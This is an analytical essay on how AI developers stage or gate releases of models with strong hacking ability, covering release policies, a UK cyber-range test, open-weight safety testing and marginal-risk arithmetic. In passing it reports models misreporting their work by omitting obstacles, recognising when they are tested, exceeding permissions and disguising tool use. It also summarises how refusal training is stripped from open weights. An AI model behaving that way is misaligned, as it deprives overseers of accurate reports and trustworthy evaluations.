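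OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both were rated Critical in cybersecurity. On OpenAI's internal test, which used V8 and Chrome flaws from June to August 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for Sol and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports these figures, along with Irregular's finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. Like its predecessor, the model failed against fully protected targets and left the 15 hardest challenges unsolved.

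Subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans all got GPT-6.2 Astra on the first day, although its stronger hacking ability should have meant a slower and narrower release by the logic of the earlier launches. The only extra step was for companies and schools, whose administrators had to switch the model on before anyone there could use it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026).

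OpenAI instead made GPT-6.2 Astra refuse more high-risk security requests by default than GPT-6 Astra does. OpenAI admitted that this blocks some legitimate research, and that the new model is less useful than the old one even for security work that its rules permit. Only a small group within Daybreak Red could get a version with fewer refusals. Other defenders had to stay on earlier models, and OpenAI gave no date for changing this.

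| Model | First outside customers | Wait for other paying customers | Default limits on security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | About 20 organisations, approved with the government | 13 days | Trained refusals and classifiers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Organisations in Daybreak | Days, according to OpenAI's plan | Stronger refusals, and a stricter setting for accounts judged risky |
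| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | None | Not released | Not released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Subscribers to the main paid plans | None | Tighter than for GPT-6 Astra |

Between June and November, OpenAI went from restricting who could use a model, and when, to restricting what the model would do for most people. It still considered the customer's identity for the small amount of work too dangerous to offer generally.

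The new arrangement suits most customers much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the model for jobs such as preparing spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. A lawyer who wants a contract checked doesn't need the model to write exploits, but waiting three months for a hacking risk to be resolved would be a serious inconvenience. Delaying the whole model holds up every customer because of a danger in a small share of its uses.

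Preventing misuse then depended entirely on the refusals and classifiers, and the evidence on these was less reassuring than in September. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model would refuse. The blogger thezvi judged in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this only partly made up for the weakness. Anyone with a subscription could now try to jailbreak the model, as with Claude Fable 5.

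The limits also put defenders who obey them at a disadvantage, because those defenders have a less helpful model than before while attackers who get past the limits have a stronger one. Some members of Daybreak Red had access to GPT-6 Cyber instead, but freelancers did not.

### Was the bar the same as for GPT-6.1?

GPT-6.2 Astra also had a fault similar to one of the reasons for shelving its predecessor. When reporting on its work, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had met, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that made this less common and said it was still investigating.

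Failing to mention a missing file is less serious than exceeding one's permissions. GPT-6.2 may well have fixed the permissions problem, since OpenAI found that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this because the reports on GPT-6.1 gave no scores to compare with those of GPT-6.2.

The tests were also becoming harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently with customers, so a passing score is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release. thezvi expected such tests to become more misleading over time, and thought OpenAI's precautions would probably not be enough if a model were seriously misaligned.

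GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model that OpenAI sold to the public after rating it High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI compared the effect to giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer. Before expanding the model's use inside the company, OpenAI checked its behaviour and improved the isolation of the company's research systems.

### The British test of December

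According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. It published the results on 1 December.

The institute had spent five months working with SpecterOps, an American security firm, to build a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The fictional company did secret commercial research, and the attacker had to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research network. The institute told the models only this goal. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the attacker to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test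 in five hours* reported that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Half took less than about 15 hours, and the typical cost was $168. The fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but it was slower and the typical cost was $429. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

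In June, officials limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers because of its hacking ability. Five months later, OpenAI sold anyone with a subscription a model that could do things Sol could not. The later model had much stronger safeguards, so this was not necessarily reckless. But it shows that a model's capabilities had come to have little effect on how many customers were approved to use it.

The test conditions matter, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of them.

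- The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products, so the result describes the ability behind the safeguards and not what a subscriber can get.
- The network had automatic protection software but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond.
- A wrongly configured router let the models pose as machines inside the network. They could reach the internal servers straight away, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.
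- An important Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards.
- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real companies.

The router error is the most serious of these, because it removed a stage of the attack. The institute, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, said the mistake gave the models a starting position of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker is already partly inside. The models still had no passwords and had to do original research to get any further. The institute plans to correct the error and test separately how models get into a network and what they can do once inside.

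Despite these flaws, the test is the best public evidence on the second of OpenAI's two conditions for a Critical rating, carrying out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. OpenAI's September evidence had mostly concerned exploits for individual products. The institute thinks its results understate what the models can do, since better tools, a larger budget or a skilled human partner could improve performance.

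Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own, and he advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. OpenAI can keep adjusting what its Astra models refuse to do, but Haigh expects open-weight models to have the same hacking ability during 2027.

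## Open-weight models: releases that cannot be withdrawn

Developers of open-weight models cannot adjust a model's refusals after release the way OpenAI does with Astra, because they cannot monitor, update or withdraw downloaded copies.

If a hosted model causes trouble among 10,000 users, its developer can cut access back to 500. But nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights, so the developer of an open-weight model has to learn whatever it wants to learn from staging before it publishes them.

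Developers also have to test open-weight models differently, because the public doesn't have to use them with their safeguards, as it does with hosted models. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI warned that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks. Toh and Jain cite research in which removing the safety training from one of Meta's open models cost less than $200 in computing. They add that a safety test covers only the version tested. Other people then retrain the model, merge it with others and publish the results without having to test them.

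### The harmful version of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It had released GPT-2 one size at a time and watched how people used each. It released the two gpt-oss models together, after trying to estimate what a determined attacker could do with the larger one.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could train the model to reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

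*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight model could become by building a harmful version itself. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars but could not have built such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to train the model until it almost never refused a dangerous request. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and on practice hacking exercises. OpenAI kept these versions private.

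The harmful version beat human experts on one written biology test but could not match them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team also removed the refusals from o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and compared the two. The harmful gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three, and it was weaker at hacking. In tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not reach High in either area. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and the company released gpt-oss.

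This was a much better test than the released model's refusal rate, which developers had usually reported. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. It is harder to rule out that they understated the added risk, because the test showed only what OpenAI's methods could draw out of the model in 2025, and anyone who kept the weights can apply better methods as they appear. This matters less for gpt-oss now that far stronger open models have come out.

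### Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026

The strongest open-weight model of late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about new models, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55 on its general index. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

Moonshot's main safety measure was to leave security content out of the model's training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general data and security exercises among the training tasks. For the version it planned to publish, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding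 work.

It then measured the difference on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to get its own code running on the target. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks. The published version failed twice as often but still succeeded on 81.0%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by training the model on security material, which is the question OpenAI had asked about gpt-oss.

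The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company's principle of avoiding open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the public versions of those models come with classifiers and account bans. Someone planning a break-in can therefore get much less help from Astra than it is capable of giving, but can get nearly all the help K3.1 Pro is capable of giving.

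Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms. Moonshot had promised on the first day to publish them by then, so the 12-day gap looks more like a timetable than a staged release. Under the licence, a company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, and the largest products must display the model's name. These terms protect Moonshot's business but do not address misuse.

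The previous model, Kimi K3, had followed the same pattern in July. The British and American government testing institutes published an assessment on 23 July, according to Forkast, four days before the weights were due. The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, according to TechInformed. They also found that it could not use any of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, to take full control, while the best closed models did so with about 20. The second finding was a fair reason to release the weights, and Moonshot did so on 27 July as planned.

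Z.ai has come closer to real staging. When it launched GLM-5.3 in the summer, it held back the weights for two weeks while it finished safety evaluations and "security hardening", as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that vetted security partners took part. On 23 November Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 as a hosted model only. It said it would publish the weights once the hardening was complete, whereas Moonshot had set a date. Hardening can make casual misuse harder, but a capable attacker with the weights can undo much of it, so the main benefit of the delay is that it gives testers time to study the model and defenders time to make repairs.

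### Two ways to approach publication

A developer can move towards open weights through a series of hosted stages. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes its Inkling models, describes the fullest version in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It suggests starting with API access for a limited group, so that defenders can find and patch weaknesses, then opening the API to everyone while monitoring for misuse. The next stage, before the weights are released, is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain the model on the developer's servers. This gives customers most of what they want from open weights, while the developer can still monitor them and cut off their access. However, hosted fine-tuning lets users draw out more dangerous abilities than an ordinary API does. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning under the name Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.

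The company says the sequence need not end in publication. At each point the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and a model that is too risky to release today may become safe to publish after defences improve. The company admits it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify each move or how to measure whether society is ready. Without those answers, a developer under pressure from competitors can decide that the evidence is good enough.

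The other approach is to publish only when the dangerous ability is already widely available. Thinking Machines relied mainly on this approach for Inkling. Its own tests, four outside organisations and a study of versions of the model trained to comply with harmful requests all suggested that Inkling would add no material risk beyond existing open models.

This reasoning allows small increases to add up, a flaw that OpenAI tried to avoid by fixing its biology threshold to the tools of 2021. The gpt-oss decision was sounder because the models also had to stay below an absolute limit, the High threshold. A developer that uses only the comparison can release any model as long as someone else has already released one that is nearly as capable.

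### Three tiers run by public bodies

In both approaches the developer decides. Toh and Jain would give that decision to public bodies, and they ask who should be able to use a system rather than how a company should release it. They propose three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Who can use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Teaching people how AI works | Anyone, without giving a name | Open |
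| AI for Exploration | Research, development and business use | Identified users, on stricter terms as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems and the highest-stakes work | Vetted organisations, with records of use | Never public |

A system's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how much damage it could do in its field, and its declared use and safety record. Each of these gives a number from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest tier that any of them indicates:

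T = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, use and safety)

Suppose the makers of Heron, the imaginary model that finds security flaws, sell it to schools as a programming tutor. Its purpose scores 1, but its hacking ability scores 3, so Heron goes into the third tier and its weights stay private. A developer can't get a dangerous model into a lower tier by describing it as educational. Schools would use a smaller model instead, which Toh and Jain argue would provide most of the teaching value.

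They considered letting developers assign tiers themselves, which is fast but has no outside check, and fixing thresholds in law, which is slow and crude. They prefer that independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers. An international standards body would publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for the internet's technical rules.

Toh and Jain concede that weights leak, that developers in some countries will publish anyway, and that the scheme needs coordination across borders. They claim only that it would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive. But whether the scheme restricts a system depends on the system's own features, not on what others have already published. If the United States adopted it, an American company could not publish a model equal to Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Americans can download K3.1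 Pro itself. The restriction would then burden American researchers and companies while protecting very little.

In October, China's government proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express. The proposal was still open for public comment when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro.

### The case for publishing

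The strongest argument for open weights is that nobody can take them away. In June, one government order led Anthropic to cut off every customer of two models within hours. No order could have done that to a model already on users' own machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists similar benefits even though its subject is the danger. An organisation can run an open model privately, without sending data to the developer, and can rely on it not to change or disappear.

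Publishing a model's weights also takes decisions away from a few companies. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Fortune (2026) noted that one company was effectively deciding who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever built. Thinking Machines argues that the people doing a job know best what an AI model should do in it, so they should be able to reshape the model themselves. But *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* points out that the computing power and expertise needed to run a large model remain concentrated. Most people therefore use a model the size of Kimi K3 through a hosting company. By the day Moonshot published K3's weights, one marketplace offered the model from seven providers, so users who lost access to one could switch to another.

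The other main benefit of open weights is that outsiders can check the model. Researchers relied largely on direct study of open models to discover how shallow trained refusals are, and AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. A developer could give vetted researchers similar access to a closed model, as Thinking Machines and Toh and Jain both recommend. That would allow much of the same safety research, but the developer would still choose the researchers, and some might hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it.

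### How long the gap lasts

Gated access to a closed model protects people only until an open model can do the same things. Researchers measure this delay by finding when closed models first reached the best open model's score. The latest figure for hacking, from 16 October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

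AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. It set models 70 short security tasks, ranging from work for technical people with little security knowledge to problems for experts with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier. In ten runs of the simulated 32-step network attack that AISI had used for Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch's later figure is not evidence that the gap has widened again, because Epoch used different tests and a different model.

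The gap is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. All these figures predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscored GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index seven weeks after Astra was released.

The gap also varies by skill. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5, which was about two months older. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In an Anthropic test that Willison quotes, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. So anyone could download a model approaching Mythos Preview's skill at this task about five months after Anthropic judged that skill too dangerous to release.

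If the gap stays at four to seven months, then between January and April 2027 open models will match what GPT-6 Astra could do at its September launch. AISI warns against assuming this, because its July results don't show whether open developers can reproduce jumps as large as Mythos Preview's. Open models would also be cheaper for attackers. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

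In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that gating is backwards because it keeps the best model from most defenders just as attackers get open models nearly as good. He was partly right in June. GLM-5.2 could already run long attacks that no company could monitor, but it could not write the kind of exploit that had worried Anthropic, so gating still kept that ability from attackers. After GLM-5.3, gating kept much less from them.

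By then the benefit depended on how many repairs defenders had made. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A software company with early access can fix its own product and send out the update within a few months. A hospital whose scanners run on software that nobody updates any more may need years to replace them, so six months of early access would not help it much.

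## The argument for finer steps as capability rises

Restricting a model can give defenders time, but only while attackers have nothing as good. That condition is one of four premises behind the wider claim that developers should release models in finer steps as capability rises.

1. A more capable model can do more good and more harm, and both vary greatly between users and between uses.
2. Tests before release miss things that real use reveals.
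3. Developers can tell users and uses apart at a tolerable cost.
4. Nobody else is already supplying the same capability to the people a developer wants to keep it from.

If all four hold, a single yes-or-no decision either blocks too many harmless uses or allows too many dangerous ones. The developer does better by setting different access for different users and uses, and by widening access as it learns. Learning from use is a reason to release in stages, and differences between users and uses are a reason to divide access, so a developer can have a good reason for one and not the other.

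### Benefits and harms grow unevenly

A model that gets better at writing software may help millions of programmers a little and a few criminals a great deal. Because of this difference, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out three approaches to cybersecurity for AI developers, which become stricter as a model's hacking ability grows. They can promote access to low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny everyone except a few selected defenders access to the most dangerous. In the most extreme case, only the developer and governments would have access.

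The main objection is that benefits grow with capability too. Restricting a very capable model deprives people of more than restricting a weak one, and nothing guarantees that harm grows faster than benefit. This is correct, and it refutes the simple argument that stronger models should always reach fewer people. The case for finer distinctions still holds. As a model improves, blocking a harmless use loses more benefit and allowing a harmful one does more harm, so telling them apart becomes more valuable. Toh and Jain warn against both errors, arguing that open access should not follow automatically from every improvement, and that fear of the strongest models is no reason to restrict fairly harmless ones.

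Capability is also only part of what makes a model dangerous. Toh and Jain rate autonomy separately, on a scale from answering direct prompts to acquiring resources, creating other agents or changing how the system itself runs. Two models with the same test scores can therefore pose very different risks. Some of an autonomous model's risk comes from its own mistakes, which can happen to any customer. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a fault of this kind. The premise that harm is concentrated in a few users fits deliberate misuse much better than a model that exceeds its instructions.

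### What tests miss

In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of its model for long tasks because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. But tests are improving, and if they could predict what happens in use, developers would have less to learn from a staged release.

The best evidence for this objection also comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In its method, researchers take real conversations that people had with an older model, remove that model's last answer, and have the new model write one instead. Another model then counts cases of misbehaviour in the new answers. Because the conversations are real, the new model is less likely to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of genuine ones and almost all of the problems in some traditional tests.

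Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared predictions from simulated deployment with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They examined kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Where the two methods could be compared, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

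The simulation was less reliable at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

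Other limits are harder to remove. The method needs conversations from an earlier release, so it makes better use of those conversations but can't replace deployment. People may also ask a more capable model to do things they never asked of the old one. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a one in ten chance of including it. The same failure would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

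### What a limited release can teach

A limited release has the same difficulty with rare events, and some simple statistics show how large the difficulty is. Suppose the true chance of a serious incident in any one session is p, and that sessions are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no incident in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

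(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

If a company gives a model to selected customers and sees no incident in 200,000 sessions, the statistical rule of three lets it be 95% confident that the incident rate is below 3 in 200,000. A rate at that limit would still produce 15,000 incidents in a billion sessions after a public release. To lower the limit to ten incidents in a billion, the company would need 300 million sessions without an incident, and a release of that size would hardly be limited.

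Real previews provide less evidence than the formula suggests. If the company's monitoring catches only half of all incidents, the limit doubles to 30,000. The sessions are also not independent. With twenty companies running 10,000 sessions each, a given company may use the model in much the same way every day, so the 200,000 sessions may contain only a few dozen kinds of work.

The formula also assumes that early users resemble later ones, which is not the case when a developer vets its early customers. Few trusted partners are attackers, so a quiet preview like the one for GPT-5.6 reveals almost nothing about how often criminals will try to misuse the model or how often they will succeed. Developers have to learn that from people they hire to attack the model, or from a wider release with close monitoring.

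A small release exposes common problems much better than rare ones. If a filter wrongly blocks one request in 50, a few hundred requests will probably reveal it. Partners can also find out what a model can do, as Mozilla did when it used Mythos Preview to search Firefox for flaws. But a small group will not think of everything. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that release to a select group provides some of the benefits of a public release, but that a full release is valuable for understanding what AI systems can really do.

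### Is staging superfluous if everything else works?

A more sweeping argument on AI safety forums is that a careful developer wouldn't need stages at all. Such a company would draw out a model's dangerous abilities in testing, leave a safety margin in case it had underestimated them, build safeguards that resist attack, and monitor for misuse. Releasing the model to a few people first would then add little. The other reason given is that most new models are only slightly better than those already on sale, so there is no large jump to smooth out.

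The reasoning is sound if developers do all of this well, but they don't yet. Outside testers found a limited jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 within hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra was at first easier to jailbreak than the model before it. Even according to the forum argument, no company was doing everything else very well. The jumps are also not always small, since exploit-writing ability rose sharply from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

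Developers could try to make the jumps in capability between releases smaller. In 2023 Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested releasing successive versions from a single training run, so that users would get a series of slightly better models instead of an occasional major upgrade (quoted in Willison, 2023). This would stage releases by capability instead of by user group, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 in increasing sizes. It helps if the dangerous ability grows smoothly and the company checks each version, since otherwise it only divides one large increase into several unchecked ones.

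Another reply is that several imperfect protections can work better than one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares this to infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infections substantially, although none is completely effective. If filters stop 95% of attackers, vetting keeps out 90%, and the two fail independently, only one attacker in 200 gets past both.

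In practice, vetting and filters often don't fail independently, because developers tend to loosen the filters for customers who pass the vetting. An attacker who steals an approved account then gets past both protections, so the combined figure of one in 200 no longer applies to vetted users.

### Can developers tell users and uses apart?

Identity checks don't reveal a person's intentions, and someone with an honest job may misuse a model later. The checks also take time and money, and turn away legitimate people who lack the right documents or employer. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that managed access is complex to run and may limit adoption. It suggests giving priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security companies.

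One way round the problem is to share a model's outputs while restricting access to the model. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a scheme in which a government or another operator keeps a highly capable system to itself and uses it to run realistic attacks on organisations that want to test their defences. These organisations never have to prove that they can be trusted with the model. Anthropic's code-scanning service with Mythos 5 works similarly.

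Limiting access to a small trusted group works unusually well for hacking capabilities, because a few trusted defenders can protect everyone who uses their software. Just Security, a website on national security law, calls the approach taken by Anthropic and OpenAI "uniquely effective for dealing with cyber risks". A small trusted group helps very few people in areas like education or office work, where the benefit depends on each person using the model directly.

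The developer can also sort people imperfectly, as long as the harm it prevents outweighs the benefit it blocks. Whether it does depends on how much harm each attacker could do.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a new model would give a million ordinary users 1 unit of benefit each and 1,000 vetted specialists 50 units each, and would let 100 attackers each do h units of harm. The company has three options.

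- It can release the model openly. Ordinary users gain 1,000,000, specialists gain 50,000, and all the attackers get the model, so the total is 1,050,000 − 100h.
- It can restrict only the risky function. Its filters make mistakes, which costs ordinary users a tenth of their benefit, and 5 attackers still get through. Specialists keep full access. The total is 950,000 − 5h.
- It can give the model only to the specialists, for a total of 50,000, assuming that none of them is an attacker.

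| Harm per attacker (h) | Open release | Risky function restricted | Vetted specialists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | **1,000,000** | 947,500 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | **900,000** | 50,000 |
| 200,000 | −18,950,000 | −50,000 | **50,000** |

Open release is best while attackers can do little harm. If h is the harm each attacker can do, restricting the function prevents 95h of harm and reduces the benefit by 100,000, so it becomes the better choice when h passes about 1,053. It stays best until h reaches 180,000, when the harm done by the 5 attackers who get through equals the extra 900,000 of benefit.

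If the company considered only an open release and a vetted one, it would switch between them at h = 10,000, where each is worth 50,000. Restricting the risky function at that point is worth 900,000, which is 850,000 more than either. If a better model doubled every benefit and every harm, this difference would double to 1,700,000. In its simplest form, the argument for finer steps at higher capability is that an intermediate option adds more value as the benefits and harms grow.

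The filters in the example can work quite badly and still be useful. If 50 of the 100 attackers got through, restricting the function would still be the best choice for any h between 2,000 and 18,000. If 90 or more got through, it would not be the best choice at any h, because the filters reduce ordinary users' benefit by a tenth and so have to stop more than a tenth of the attackers.

If just one attacker gets in among the specialists, the vetted release's total falls to 50,000 − h. Restricting the function is then the better choice until h reaches 190,000, and above that the company should not release the model at all. Such a breach is realistic, since a few people got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The calculation also assumes a fixed benefit of 50 units per specialist, which could be far too low if their work repaired software that a million people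 use. A vetted release would then be worth much more.

In practice, companies don't know h, the harm an attacker could do. They can often estimate roughly how many requests a filter blocks by mistake, but h may be anywhere from a nuisance to a disaster, and the best choice changes twice within that range. Written capability thresholds are a rough substitute for measuring h, because they mark the point at which a company thinks the harm could be severe.

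### When attackers have another model

In the example, attackers depend entirely on the company's model. Suppose instead that all 100 attackers use an equally capable open-weight model that is free to download. They now do 100h of harm whatever the company decides. Open release is worth 1,050,000 − 100h, restricting the function 950,000 − 100h, and a vetted release 50,000 − 100h. Open release is therefore better than restricting the function by 100,000 at every value of h. Gating may lose less than that, because ordinary users can switch to the open model too, but it still prevents no harm.

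This reasoning is based on marginal risk, which counts only the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing an open-weight model with both existing tools and closed models. If the new model only offers what people can already get cheaply and easily, it adds minimal risk. The framework acknowledges that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

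A free model usually gives an attacker some, but not all, of the help that the company's model would. If the free model lets an attacker do 80% as much harm, keeping the attacker away from the company's model prevents only the other 20%. Restricting the function then prevents 19h instead of 95h, and is worthwhile only when h exceeds about 5,263, five times the earlier figure. The company needs to know how close the alternatives come to its own model, which is harder to establish than whether any exist.

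The free model may also turn out to be less safe than it seemed on the day of its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can jailbreak it. Later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. As attackers learn to get more out of the free model, restricting a closed model achieves less, so the closed model's marginal risk falls.

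Marginal risk can also mislead when several companies apply it at once. If two companies have the same new model and h is 10,000, most attackers get nothing as long as both companies restrict the risky function. But once one company releases the model openly, the other's restriction protects nobody and only inconveniences its customers. Each company can then justify an open release by pointing to the other, although both would have done better to hold back. Rules that bind both companies would avoid this outcome, but separate calculations may not.

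The strongest reply to the whole objection is that open models usually take time to match closed ones. In hacking, they have recently trailed by about four to seven months. A developer can restrict a function during that interval and then lift the restriction. Withholding the model from defenders as well would waste that time, and *Asymmetry by Design* warns that it could leave organisations exposed to attackers who are already using similar tools.

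### Economic models of gradual release

The example treats release as a single choice, but a company can also change its mind as it learns. Several groups of economists have used mathematical models to study how quickly society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm and whether adoption can be reversed.

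Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy made up of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, the damage in each sector that uses it is proportional to how good the technology has become, and some sectors will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Simplified slightly, a sector should switch when

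N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck with the new technology. The term in square brackets is the long-run loss, which is the old technology's output plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. δ is the damage as a multiple of output, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and gₒ and gₙ are the growth rates with the old and new technologies. Sectors that could suffer little damage should switch early, and dangerous ones should wait until μ has fallen.

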